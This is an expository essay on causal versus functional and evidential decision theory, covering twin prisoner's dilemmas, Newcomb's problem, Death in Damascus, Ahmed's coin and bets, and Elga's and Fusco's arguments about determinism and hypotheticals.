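Once the virus is out, refusing costs more than paying. But an agent that would refuse doesn't meet the virus, so the better policy is to refuse, and the agent never has to bear the cost of doing so. Soares and Fallenstein compare such an agent to one that cannot tell whether it is really seeing the virus or is only part of the blackmailer's forecast. They also argue that an agent loses nothing by choosing among policies, because "do whatever looks best after each observation" is one of the policies it can choose. An agent restricted to that policy cannot imitate all the others.

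The advantage of refusing shrinks if the researcher sometimes releases the virus against an agent that would refuse, through a bad forecast or out of spite. If she does this with probability e, and always releases it against an agent that would pay, then refusing loses 150e million on average and paying loses 100 million. Refusing is the better policy as long as e is below two thirds.

### Imperfect links

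In the twin dilemma from the first section, suppose the other player matches the agent with probability q, whichever action she chooses. If she cooperates, she gets 2 when they match and 0 otherwise, so her expected payoff is 2q. If she defects, she gets 1 when they match and 3 otherwise, so her expected payoff is q + 3(1 − q), or 3 − 2q. Cooperating is better when q is greater than 3/4.

| q | Cooperate | Defect |
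|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when q, the probability that the other player makes the same choice, exceeds (T − S) / (T − S + R − P). Here T is the lone defector's payoff, S is the lone cooperator's, R is the payoff for mutual cooperation and P is the payoff for mutual defection. In a two-player game with Hofstadter's payoffs, the threshold is 5/7, or about 0.71. In Yudkowsky and Soares's twin dilemma, mutual cooperation yields a million dollars and mutual defection a thousand, and the threshold is 0.5005, the same figure that Lewis found.

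These thresholds assume that the match is equally good for both actions. An opponent who defects nine times in ten whatever the agent does will match a defector 90 per cent of the time but a cooperator only 10 per cent. With the twin dilemma's payoffs, cooperating is worth twice the probability that the opponent cooperates given that the agent does. Defecting is worth 1 plus twice the probability that the opponent cooperates given that the agent defects. Cooperation is therefore better only if the first probability exceeds the second by more than one half. For this opponent the two are equal. (A causal decision theorist, who replaces the observed action with an intervention, makes them equal for every opponent and always defects.)

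Altair considers an opponent who runs the agent's own algorithm with probability s and otherwise cooperates with some fixed probability. Cooperating raises the probability that the opponent cooperates by exactly s, because the agent's choice doesn't affect the fixed part. With these payoffs, the agent should cooperate if s is above one half, whatever that fixed probability is.

Soares and Fallenstein drew the graph they would want an agent to use against an opponent who does the same as the agent 80 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise:

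```
         A()         X
        /   \       /
       /     \     /
      v       v   v
      A         O
       \       /
        \     /
         v   v
           U
```

A() is the agent's algorithm, A is her action, O is the opponent's action and U is her utility. X is a random variable that makes the opponent copy the algorithm's output with probability 0.8 and reverse it with probability 0.2. If the agent sets A() to "cooperate", the opponent cooperates with probability 0.8 and her expected utility is 1.6. If she sets it to "defect", the opponent cooperates with probability 0.2 and her expected utility is 1.4. Setting A instead would not affect O, because no arrow runs from A to O.

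The match rate alone does not determine this graph. An opponent who has a 60 per cent chance of being an exact copy, and otherwise tosses a fair coin, also matches the agent 80 per cent of the time. A stranger whose upbringing happens to resemble hers might match her just as often. Soares and Fallenstein thought that constructing the right graph would be harder than finding every perfect copy of an algorithm, because it would also have to cover algorithms that correlate with the agent's without referring to it, and other agents whose models of her are flawed. Altair likewise says that there is not yet an algorithm for deciding where to put such nodes and with what probabilities.

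### Which function does a machine compute?

An agent's policy may often have no objective tie to other parts of the world. MacAskill argues that no objective fact settles whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like an ordinary one, except that it shows a minus sign whenever ours would not and omits it whenever ours would show one. If the sign means the same in both countries, the foreign calculator computes the negative of each answer. If it means "positive" there, the two calculators compute the same function and differ only in notation. The foreign calculator is physically the same under both readings. MacAskill concludes that even when a predictor simulates an agent, whether the predictor has run her algorithm depends on an arbitrary choice about how to read the symbols.

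The example is a weaker objection to logical dependence than it seems. Under either reading, the foreign display depends on the same sum as ours, and anyone who knows how the two displays are related can infer one from the other. Two machines can therefore be linked without computing the same function. An opponent who always does the reverse of what the agent's algorithm outputs is tied to her as firmly as a twin, and her graph can include either just as easily. She needs to know which one she faces, but she can learn that from what the opponent's outputs do, such as which button they press, regardless of how the outputs are labelled.

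MacAskill raises a broader version of the worry. On most accounts of physical computation, a system computes a function if its physical states map onto the steps of the computation. With enough freedom in choosing the map, almost any system computes almost any function. Some process in the American economy might then map onto the agent's algorithm. If her algorithm had given a different output, the economy might also have been different, which would change the value of her options in a way that has nothing to do with her choice.

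A natural reply is to restrict which maps count. If someone had pressed other keys on a calculator, its display would have changed to match, and one short rule for reading the display works for every sum. A map from the economy to the agent's algorithm would probably fit only the events that actually occurred, and whoever drew it up would already have to know both the economic data and the algorithm's steps, so the map would be doing the computing. This restriction excludes the most far-fetched maps, but it doesn't specify exactly how simple a map must be or how many other inputs it must handle correctly. MacAskill grants that the best answer to his objection would be a convincing account of when two processes run the same algorithm, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't offer one. They assume that an agent correctly identifies what depends on her algorithm, without saying how.

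## What happens when causal decision theory cuts the link?

In the twin dilemma, a causal decision theorist defects even when she knows she is playing against her twin. She starts with p, the probability that her twin cooperates, and uses the same p to judge both options because nothing she does affects her twin. If she cooperates, she gets 2 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so cooperating is worth 2p. If she defects, she gets 3 with probability p and 1 otherwise, so defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1. As Soares and Fallenstein note, defecting is worth more whatever p is, so she can choose without working out p. Her twin does the same, so each gets 1, though both would have gotten 2 if they had cooperated.

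The trouble is that she assigns an impossible payoff to the action she doesn't expect to take. Suppose she is sure that she will defect. She is then sure that her twin will too, so p is 0. She values defecting at 1, which is what she will get, and cooperating at 0, which is what someone gets by cooperating with a defector. Twins can't produce that outcome. If she were instead sure that she would cooperate, she would value cooperating at what she would get, but defecting at 3, which twins can't produce either.

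### Four claims that can't all be true

Let f be the twins' shared decision algorithm, and suppose that both will in fact defect. To judge cooperation, the agent has to imagine cooperating. If she tries to leave the rest of the case as it is, she ends up with four claims:

1. The agent cooperates.
2. The agent's body does what f outputs.
3. Her twin's body does what f outputs.
4. Her twin defects.

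Claims 1 and 2 imply that f outputs "cooperate". Claims 3 and 4 imply that it outputs "defect" on the same input. A function has only one output for each input, so the four claims can't all be true. Any three of them are consistent, so dropping one is enough. Claim 1 describes the action she wants to judge, so she has to keep it and drop claim 2, 3 or 4.

| Claim she gives up | What she imagines | Her payoff |
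|---|---|---|
| Her body does what f outputs | f outputs "defect", but her body cooperates | 0 |
| Her twin's body does what f outputs | f outputs "cooperate", but her twin's body defects | 0 |
| Her twin defects | f outputs "cooperate", and both cooperate | 2 |

When a causal decision theorist intervenes on her action, she cuts it off from f, the algorithm that normally determines it, while her twin still follows f. She therefore gives up the claim that her own body does what f outputs. A functional decision theorist instead imagines that f has a different output and that both bodies follow it, so she gives up the claim that her twin defects. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the causal hypothetical to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336.

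The causal decision theorist imagines a malfunction that is physically possible but that the case as described rules out, so she is judging cooperation by what would happen in a different case. The functional decision theorist instead imagines that f outputs "cooperate". This involves no malfunction, but it is mathematically impossible if f actually outputs "defect" on that input.

An imperfect twin removes the contradiction. Suppose the opponent matches the agent 90 per cent of the time, whichever action she chooses. She can then cooperate while her opponent defects, and one cooperator in ten will have this happen to her. The causal hypothetical is now consistent with the case, but it discards information. If c is the agent's probability that she herself will cooperate, her probability that the opponent cooperates is:

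p = 0.9c + 0.1(1 − c) = 0.1 + 0.8c

The match rate does affect p, but she uses the same p for both options, so defecting is still worth exactly one unit more. She doesn't take into account that her opponent is far more likely to cooperate if she does. An agent who did take this into account would cooperate at this match rate.

### The case for holding the twin's action fixed

Causal decision theorists know all this but still defect. Their main argument is dominance, which rests on a principle that Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, takes from the philosopher James Joyce. The principle applies to events that don't depend causally on the agent's choice. If she would prefer one action supposing that such an event happens, and also supposing that it doesn't, she should prefer that action. The requirement of causal independence rules out the lazy student's argument, because studying affects whether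 he passes, but it allows the argument for defection, because the agent's choice has no effect on her twin.

To illustrate the argument, suppose a friend of the agent can see into the twin's room, where the twin has already pressed a button. Whichever button it was, the friend will hope that the agent defects, and it seems odd for the agent to ignore what a well-informed friend is certain to want for her. However, because the twins are exact, a friend who has seen what one did also knows what the other will do. If the twin cooperated, the agent will too, so the friend is hoping for something that can't happen.

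Yudkowsky and Soares reply that each way of constructing hypotheticals has its own notion of dominance. Defecting is always better if we hold the twin's action fixed, but cooperating is better if we instead hold fixed the fact that the two actions match. A causal decision theorist who appeals to dominance has therefore already assumed that the twin's action should be held fixed, so the appeal can't justify that assumption.

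She does have a reason for her decision, though. The twin's action is a particular event in another room, perhaps one that happened yesterday. *Decision-making under determinism* sets out the causalist view in these terms: its example is a twin who may have raised an arm yesterday in a similar problem, and since no one has causal control over other people's past actions, an agent should hold them fixed when she evaluates her options. (The same reasoning gets into difficulty when she also tries to hold the past and the laws of nature fixed.)

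She can also deny that her hypothetical commits her to a false belief. She expects both herself and her twin to defect, and she is right. An engineer who knows that a bridge will only ever carry cars can still sensibly ask how it would bear a train. Any hypothetical about an action that an agent won't take has to depart from the facts somewhere. The inconsistency among the four claims shows which fact causal decision theory changes, but it doesn't by itself refute the theory or settle whether an agent should choose on that basis.

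Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, adds that a deliberating agent's beliefs about what she is about to do are closely tied to the immediate causes of her doing it, so she can create evidence about her choice that outweighs any earlier correlation between her actions and the state of the world. This helps explain how she can treat her choice as open even when statistics about people like her suggest otherwise. It is less useful for separating her choice from an exact twin's, because the twin is creating the same evidence by the same reasoning.

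### Does the case reward irrationality?

People who take one box in Newcomb's problem usually end up far richer than people who take both, so causal decision theorists have often had to explain why they aren't rich if they are so rational. In one of two answers Lu reports, Allan Gibbard and William Harper replied that if someone good at predicting behaviour richly rewards predicted irrationality, then irrationality will be richly rewarded, and this is no reason to call it rational.

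Joyce (1999) answers that the comparison is unfair because the two groups choose from different options. A person who takes both boxes has most likely found box B empty, so she chose $1,000 over nothing. A person who takes only box B has most likely found it full, so she took $1,000,000 when she could have had $1,001,000. She is richer because she had better options. The same argument applies to twins. A cooperator faces a cooperating twin and can get 2 or 3, while a defector faces a defecting twin and can get 0 or 1.

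Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some problems reward bad reasoning. A predictor could pay only agents who always choose the option that comes first in the alphabet, but that wouldn't make alphabetical order a good guide to choice. Newcomb's predictor, however, responds only to a forecast of what the agent will do, not to how the agent decides, and any agent is free to take one box. Calling that choice irrational assumes the answer to the question under dispute.

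They call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem, and they prefer to judge theories by how well their followers do in fair problems. They admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. For example, someone could keep a copy of a functional decision theorist and punish anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on behaviour, yet it seems rigged against the functional decision theorist. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, doubts that comparisons of wealth show much. He argues that for almost any two theories, someone can devise cases in which one does better on average than the other, and he describes a series of choices in which followers of EDT predictably do worse than followers of CDT. He is criticising EDT rather than FDT, but his point counts against any quick inference from wealth to rationality.

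### Death in Damascus

The dominance argument applies only when one action is better in every state of the world. Gibbard and Harper popularised a story in which neither action is better in every state. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death is waiting because his appointment book already listed Aleppo.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, Death wrote the book using a perfect forecast of where the agent would be. The agent values survival at $1,000,000, and fleeing costs her $1,000.

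| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent stays** | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| **Agent flees** | $999,000 | −$1,000 |

Death will be in Damascus if she stays and in Aleppo if she flees. She dies either way, so she may as well stay and save $1,000.

A causal decision theorist has more trouble. Let s be her probability that she will stay. Death's forecast is perfect, so s is also her probability that he is in Damascus. She holds that probability fixed while she compares her options:

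- Staying is worth 1,000,000 × (1 − s).
- Fleeing is worth 1,000,000 × s − 1,000.

If she is 90 per cent confident that she will stay, staying is worth $100,000 and fleeing is worth $899,000, so she prefers to flee. But once she realises she is going to flee, she expects Death in Aleppo and prefers to stay, so each decision undermines itself. This doesn't happen in Newcomb's problem, because taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more at every probability. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) uses this contrast to criticise an attempt to reconcile CDT and EDT through a model of deliberation. The deliberation always reaches the same conclusion in Newcomb's problem but not in Death in Damascus.

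The dominance argument and the instability may have a common source. *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* concerns a relative of Joyce's principle. Suppose two actions are equally rational if some causally independent event doesn't happen. By this principle, whichever is more rational if the event does happen is more rational overall. Orthodox CDT satisfies the principle, and the paper argues that, given minimal assumptions, any theory that does so will sometimes give unstable advice.

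Joyce proposed in 2012 that the agent should treat her own evaluations as evidence. Levinstein and Soares explain the procedure, which uses a model of deliberation by the philosopher Brian Skyrms. When fleeing looks better, the agent becomes somewhat more confident that she will flee, but not certain. She then revises her opinion about where Death is, evaluates both options again, and repeats the process. It ends when neither option looks better than the other:

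1,000,000 × (1 − s) = 1,000,000 × s − 1,000

s = 1,001,000 / 2,000,000 = 0.5005

She ends up 50.05 per cent confident that she will stay and 49.95 per cent confident that she will flee. The probabilities aren't quite equal because staying is cheaper, and a slightly higher chance of finding Death in Damascus exactly cancels that advantage. Each option then looks worth $499,500 to her.

Causal decision theorists disagree about what she should do next. According to Levinstein and Soares, Joyce allows her to take either option, while Frank Arntzenius thinks CDT tells her only what to believe. Arntzenius and Wallace have also defended the idea that deliberation ends in a "mixed" decision. Plommer (2015) argues in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* that this defence depends in many cases on miscalculating expected utilities, and tentatively prefers Joyce's version. Levinstein and Soares assume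 that the agent will act as if she had tossed a mental coin weighted to match her confidence. Death can predict how the coin will land, though she can't. She therefore flees almost half the time, pays $1,000 for the journey and dies in Aleppo.

### The coin that Death can't predict

The philosopher Arif Ahmed turned this into an argument against CDT in 2014 by letting the agent buy a coin whose toss is truly random. Death can foresee whether she will buy it but not how it will land. If she pays $1 for the coin and lets the toss decide where she goes, she has a 50 per cent chance of surviving, whereas without it she is certain to die.

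A causal decision theorist refuses to buy it. The coin sends her to each city half the time, so before the price of the coin she values it at the average of staying and fleeing:

½ × 1,000,000 × (1 − s) + ½ × (1,000,000 × s − 1,000) = 499,500

The s cancels out, so the coin is worth $499,500 whatever she believes about Death, or $499,499 after she pays for it. The $499,500 is the average of what she expects from staying and from fleeing, and an average can't be higher than both of the numbers that go into it. At every value of s, then, either staying or fleeing looks at least $1 better than buying the coin, so thinking harder about where Death is won't change her mind.

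Yudkowsky and Soares give $500,500 instead of $499,500 because they count the $1,000 that she saves by staying as a gain, rather than counting it as a loss if she flees. This raises the value of every option by $1,000, so the comparison between them doesn't change.

She refuses the coin even though she correctly believes that it would give her an even chance and that she will die if she chooses for herself. She bases her decision instead on a hypothetical in which Death's location stays fixed while hers varies, and in that hypothetical her own choice seems as unpredictable to Death as the coin.

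Joyce answered the argument in 2018. Gallow explains the answer with two vials, one of water and one of poison, in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of the book that contains it. A predictor who is right 60 per cent of the time has put the poison in whichever vial she expects the agent to drink. The agent can pay a small fee to let a coin decide. The agent's chance of drinking the poison is 60 per cent if she chooses for herself and 50 per cent if she uses the coin.

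On Joyce's account, she deliberates until she is equally likely to take the left vial or the right one. She can't reason any further, because leaning towards either vial is evidence that it holds the poison. She then simply "picks" one, by a process that doesn't respond to how good the options are. Joyce also describes a different decision, in which she first chooses between using the coin and leaving the choice of vial to her later self. CDT favours the coin in that case, because her later pick is an effect of her present choice and she knows that such picks tend to go badly. He suggests that people who want to buy the coin are mistaking a single choice among three options for this two-stage choice.

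Gallow, who calls himself a lapsed causal decision theorist, isn't persuaded by Joyce's answer. In both decisions, the agent's reasoning may give way to a process that leads to poison 60 per cent of the time, and that process is still in the future while she reasons. He can't see why she should consider its track record in one case and ignore it in the other. The answer does follow from CDT, because each vial is among the agent's three options and "pick a vial" isn't. But it makes a life-or-death difference depend on how one divides up the options.

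*Dicing with death*, a blog post by a self-described friend of CDT, takes another approach. An agent who can't settle on a city needs something to break the tie, and the post asks whether Death can predict the tie-breaker as well as the coin. Survival is worth 10 and death 0, and d is the price of the coin. At first sight, the average results are these:

| What Death can predict | Follower of CDT | Follower of EDT |
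|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 5 − d |
| The coin only | 5 | 0 |
| The tie-breaker only | 0 | 5 − d |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Ahmed's argument depends on the third row. The post argues that even there, CDT doesn't recommend staying undecided between the two cities. An undecided agent can be sure that Death will find her, so either city, or the coin, looks better to her than indecision. But settling on one city makes the other look better, and if she is sure she will toss the coin, going straight to either city looks better because it saves the fee. No state of mind is stable, so CDT may give no recommendation, or it may need a further rule for ranking unstable states. Tossing the coin ranks best among them by the measure the post suggests.

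To weaken the intuition behind Ahmed's argument, the post changes the case so that the agent loses both arms if she tosses the coin. If she is fairly sure that she will toss it, she should think that Death is equally likely to be in either city. She could then walk to Aleppo with an even chance of surviving and keep her arms. This makes tossing the coin seem less obviously right, although if she acted on this thought, she would no longer be someone who tosses the coin.

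Other replies question the story or add to the theory. Lu argues that the case is incomplete until someone explains how Death can predict every choice except those made with the coin. Given such an explanation, he thinks, it is no longer clear that one should buy the coin, and a causal decision theorist may reasonably refuse. *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* keeps CDT's hypotheticals but lets the agent be averse to risk, and considers how this fits with Joyce's kind of deliberation. Lu's demand for an explanation is fair, but there is a simple one in the versions that Yudkowsky and Soares and Levinstein and Soares discuss, where Death can work out the agent's decision procedure and the coin isn't part of it.

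Levinstein and Soares also describe a case in which neither deliberation nor a tie-breaker can help. In Death on Olympus, the agent can stay in Damascus, travel free to Aleppo, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. She values immortality at $1,000. If she dies on Olympus, she talks with the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her. The table shows her net payoffs.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
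|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent in Aleppo** | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **Agent in Damascus** | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| **Agent on Olympus** | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Climbing is worse than going to either city wherever Death is, so a causal decision theorist won't climb, whatever she believes about Death's plans. She goes to one of the cities, where she dies and gets nothing. An agent who climbs also meets Death but gets 500. Levinstein and Soares think this is a decisive objection to every standard version of CDT. A committed causal decision theorist may reply that the same reasoning already leads her to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and miss the million dollars that one-boxers get.

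### Rewriting oneself before and after being copied

CDT also gives an agent reasons to stop using it. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an artificial agent that can rewrite its own code. Someone will copy it, and it will then play the twin dilemma against its copy. If the agent follows CDT and leaves its code alone, both will defect and get 1. If it first rewrites itself to cooperate with its copy, the copy will inherit the change, and both will get 2. Because the rewrite happens before the copying, it causes the copy to cooperate, so the agent has a causal reason to make it.

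Suppose the agent misses this chance to rewrite its code and gets another after the copying, at the same moment as its copy. The agent now treats the copy's code as fixed, because nothing it does to itself can affect a separate machine. It expects to lose one unit if it rewrites itself to cooperate, so it leaves its code alone. Its copy reasons identically, and both defect. The agent has the same goals as before and differs only in when it constructs its hypotheticals.

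CDT would be right to treat the copies as independent if an outsider reprogrammed just one of them after the copying. The outsider would break the link, since the copies would no longer run the same algorithm, and she should make the one she reprograms defect. Soares and Fallenstein object that an agent deciding for itself isn't in the outsider's position.

According to Soares and Fallenstein, a CDT agent that can rewrite itself at time t will choose to judge all its later actions by their causal effects as seen from t. The new agent will do well in problems that begin after t, such as when someone reads its code and predicts what it will do, but it will do as badly as before in problems that began earlier.

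Anyone who has kept the agent's original code can exploit this. Soares and Fallenstein call their example retro blackmail. As in the earlier virus case, the agent loses $150 million if it refuses and $100 million if it pays, but now the researcher works from the agent's original code, and the agent can rewrite itself before she decides.

Suppose the agent considers a patch that would make it refuse to pay. Let r be the probability, according to the researcher's analysis, that the agent will leave itself unpatched and pay. The virus appears with probability r, and a CDT agent holds r fixed because the researcher is analysing old code that the agent can't change.

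| | Loss if r stays fixed | Loss if the forecast matches the choice |
|---|---|---|
| **Install the patch** | 150r million | Nothing |
| **Leave the code alone** | 100r million | $100 million |

With r fixed, the patch only makes things worse, because it would make the agent refuse a demand that was cheaper to accept. If r is 1, the patch appears to cost the agent $50 million, and Soares and Fallenstein say the agent would pay $49 million to avoid it. The researcher can foresee that the agent will avoid the patch, so she releases the virus and collects $100 million.

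Acting earlier doesn't help the agent. The original code already exists when the agent starts running, so nothing the agent does can change what that code contained. But what its programmers write causes both the agent's behaviour and the researcher's forecast, so even programmers who follow CDT have reason to build an agent that refuses to pay.

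## Does determinism make every imagined alternative inconsistent?

The causal hypothetical in the twin dilemma contradicts the description of the case. If determinism is true, the same charge applies to almost any hypothetical about something that didn't happen. Laws of nature are deterministic if the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws, fixes its state at every other time. Suppose that the laws are like this and that an agent will in fact keep her hand down. Anyone who imagines her raising it has to deal with three claims that can't all be true:

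1. In 1900 the world was in the state it was actually in.
2. The actual laws of nature hold without exception.
3. The agent raises her hand.

An evidential decision theorist who conditions on raising her hand keeps her beliefs about the laws of nature but changes her beliefs about the past. Her hypothetical is consistent with everything she knows, because she doesn't know the state of the world in 1900 in enough detail to work out what she will do. But if she is going to keep her hand down, the hypothetical still conflicts with the actual past. So a critic of CDT has to show that its hypotheticals contradict the wrong facts, not just that they contradict some facts.

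### Lewis's small miracles

Lewis imagined alternatives by keeping the past the same and letting the laws differ. *Causal Decision Theory is false*, a draft discussed further below, illustrates his account with Nixon's washing machine. Nixon didn't press the button, and the question is whether his clothes would have been ready an hour later if he had. We imagine a world exactly like ours until just before he would press it. Then a neuron fires in his brain that didn't fire in ours, he presses the button, and everything afterwards follows the ordinary laws. Lewis called the neuron's firing a small miracle. It violates our laws but not those of the imagined world, which are slightly different, so the hypothetical contains no contradiction.

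Lewis had a reason to hold the past fixed. McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* gives the example of Fred, who teeters on the edge of a roof and then steps down to safety. One onlooker says that Fred would have died if he had jumped. Another replies that Fred isn't suicidal and would have jumped only if there had been a net, so he would have lived. Both seem right, but only the first onlooker is talking about the effects of jumping.

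Other philosophers would rather keep the laws. Cian Dorr instead lets the microscopic past differ, while the past as people would describe it stays much the same. One of his examples, which McNamara discusses, shows an odd consequence of allowing miracles. Frank has spent his career defending a deterministic law, L, which is true. On Lewis's account, if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, a miracle would have occurred, so L would have been false and Frank would have devoted his career to a mistake.

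For most decisions it doesn't matter who is right, because neither a stray neuron firing nor a slightly different arrangement of particles in 1900 would change how washing machines work. It matters when the agent's payoff depends on the laws of nature or on the distant past.

### Betting on the laws and on the past

Arif Ahmed, who devised the coin that Death can't predict, also devised bets of both kinds. In McNamara's version of the bet on the laws, an agent is almost certain that L is true. She must choose between a bet that pays $1 if L is true and one that pays $1 if it is false. Betting on L seems obviously right, but Lewis's account gives these results:

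| How things are | Betting on L would pay | Betting against L would pay |
|---|---|---|
| L is true and she bets on it | $1 | $1 |
| L is true and she bets against it | $0 | $0 |
| L is false whatever she does | $0 | $1 |

If L is true and she bets on it, she wins. But if she had bet against it, a small miracle would have made L false, so she would have won that bet too. Betting against L is therefore never worse, so CDT permits it, and requires it if she gives the last row a nonzero probability.

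The bet on the past is more damaging. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Suzie is certain of determinism and also thinks her choices are free, at least in the sense that a decision theory should be able to advise her. She can raise her hand or lower it. Let P be the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws, determines that she now lowers her hand. Each movement commits her to a bet on P.

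| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Suzie raises her hand** | $10 | −$1 |
| **Suzie lowers her hand** | $1 | −$10 |

Nothing Suzie does now affects what happened in 10 million BC, so a causal decision theorist uses the same probability p for P in both rows. Raising her hand is worth 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1 dollars, and lowering it is worth p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10 dollars, so raising it is worth $9 more whatever p is.

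But Suzie also knows that if she raises her hand, the past didn't determine that she would lower it, so P is false and she loses $1. If she lowers her hand, P is true and she wins $1. CDT tells her to raise her hand, even though she knows that anyone who takes that bet loses and anyone who takes the other wins.

Ahmed also describes the payoffs as a bet against the laws of nature. If we hold the past fixed, Suzie can win the $10 only in a world where the actual laws fail. So by raising her hand, she stakes $1, at ten to one, on a violation within the next five minutes, and she is certain that there won't be one.

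A causal decision theorist may say that this is just Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, where she already advises people to take the smaller sum. Ahmed's first reply is that everyone he has asked, in philosophy seminars and in pubs, would lower their hand. An informal poll doesn't show what is rational, but the causal decision theorists he asked denied that CDT recommends raising the hand, instead of defending that choice. He also points out that only a strange person would believe in a perfect predictor, whereas plenty of sensible people are determinists.

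The example doesn't depend on certainty either. Ahmed considers laws under which the past makes Suzie's action only 80 per cent probable, and changes the payoffs to $3 and −$1 for raising her hand and $1 and −$3 for lowering it. Raising still dominates lowering, yet people who raise their hands lose 20 cents on average, while people who lower them gain 20 cents.

### Elga's dilemma

CDT goes wrong about the laws because of Lewis's miracles, and about the past because it holds the past fixed. *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (Elga 2021) proves that no other way of constructing hypotheticals would give causal decision theorists everything they want.

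He uses two decisions in which an agent has the same beliefs and the same two options, raising her hand or keeping it down. D says that certain deterministic laws hold, and she thinks D more likely than not. In the bet on the laws, she endorses D by raising her hand and denies it by keeping her hand down, and she cares only about being right. In the other decision, Newcomb on the past, H says that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with D, entails that she raises her hand. Her payoffs have the same structure as in Newcomb's problem, with M for the million and T for the thousand:

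| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Raise hand** | M | 0 |
| **Keep hand down** | M + T | T |

Elga shows that three premises are inconsistent:

- Bet: the bet on the laws is a possible situation, and the agent should raise her hand in it.
- Two-box: Newcomb on the past is a possible situation, and she should keep her hand down in it.
- Suppositional: some suppositional decision theory gets all such cases right.

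In a suppositional theory, an agent values an option by averaging the values of the possibilities, weighting each by its probability on the supposition that she takes that option. The only requirement on supposing is that it turns her probabilities into new ones that give the option probability 1. EDT and all the standard versions of CDT are suppositional theories.

The proof begins with the probabilities that some such theory would assign:

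| Supposition | H and D | H but not D | Neither | D but not H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **She raises her hand** | a | b | c | 0 |
| **She keeps it down** | 0 | d | f | e |

The zeros follow from the definition of H. If D and H are both true, she raises her hand, and if D is true and H is false, she doesn't.

In the bet on the laws, raising her hand wins with probability a, and keeping it down wins with probability d + f. Bet therefore requires a > d + f. In Newcomb on the past, H has probability a + b if she raises her hand and d if she keeps it down. Two-box has to hold however large M is compared with T, so raising her hand must not make H more probable, which means a + b ≤ d. But then a is at most d, which contradicts Bet.

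Suppose, for example, that she is 90 per cent confident in D and that neither supposition changes this. If she raises her hand, D can be true only if H is, so the probability of H must be at least 90 per cent. If she keeps her hand down, D can be true only if H is false, so the probability of H can be at most 10 per cent. So she can't hold H fixed as well. Elga proves that no way of supposing can hold both H and D fixed for an agent who thinks D more likely than not.

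Each premise can be rejected, but Elga finds drawbacks in every way of doing so. Someone could reject Bet by claiming that our choices influence what the laws are. Evidential decision theorists already reject Two-box, and anyone who shares Dorr's view that the laws stay fixed while the past varies could reject it too. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, propose a more selective theory. As Elga describes it, the agent ignores any combination of an act and a hypothesis about what depends on that act if the combination conflicts with the laws. In Suzie's case, removing the outcomes that determinism excludes leaves a loss of $1 for raising her hand and a gain of $1 for lowering it. This gives the right answer, but Ahmed argues that CDT itself gives weight to all four outcomes, and that removing two of them changes the theory.

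### Fusco's reply

In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2023) accepts Elga's algebra but rejects his assumption that the agent evaluates her options with the same probabilities in both decisions. Fusco first treats the laws as a predictor. The agent is sure that some laws predict what she will do, and she is confident that those laws are D. She doesn't know what D predicts, because she doesn't know the initial conditions. H is then D's prediction that she will raise her hand. As she becomes more confident that she will raise it, she becomes more confident in H.

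Fusco illustrates the effect with an agent in Hoboken, New Jersey, who can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A very good predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if it predicted that she would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if it predicted that she would go. From long habit, she starts out 75 per cent confident that she will stay and that the predictor forecast this, so staying is worth $7.50 to her and going is worth $3.75. In Skyrms's model of deliberation, she leans towards staying, which makes staying look even better, until she is certain that she will stay.

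In a second version with different prizes, the predictor has put $20 in her bank account if the forecast was that she would stay, and $5 is waiting in Secaucus regardless of the forecast. This is a Newcomb problem in which going always gets her $5 more than staying, so she becomes certain that she will go. She started both deliberations with the same probabilities but ended them with different ones.

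According to Fusco, the agent in Elga's two decisions likewise grows confident in H as she decides to bet on the laws, and confident that H is false as she decides to keep her hand down in Newcomb on the past. Elga has shown that nobody can make both choices while using the same probabilities at the moment of choice, but to refute CDT he would have to show that nobody can make both when starting from the same probabilities.

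If the agent faces both decisions at once, with one movement of her hand, she has a single problem in which the prizes add up. Keeping her hand down is then better in every state only if T is larger than the prize for a correct bet on the laws. Suppose T is $1,000. If the prize is $100, she should keep her hand down. If it is $2,000, Fusco's theory lets her raise it, even if she began by expecting not to. (Fusco, unlike Skyrms, allows an agent to head for an option that will look best only once she is confident of taking it, so her agent may collect the $15 in Secaucus.)

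This answers Elga's main proof as he stated it, but it leaves open what the agent should suppose about the option she is rejecting. Imagine she has become almost certain that she will raise her hand to bet on D, in which she is 90 per cent confident. She must then be at least about 90 per cent confident in H. If she now supposes that she keeps her hand down, H and D can't both be true under that supposition. If H is still true, as it would be on Lewis's account, D is false, and betting against D looks like a near-certain win. To prefer betting on D, she has to give up H under the supposition. In Newcomb on the past, however, she has to hold the past fixed and give up D. Elga's result about holding both fixed concerns a single set of probabilities, so it applies at the end of her deliberation as much as at the start.

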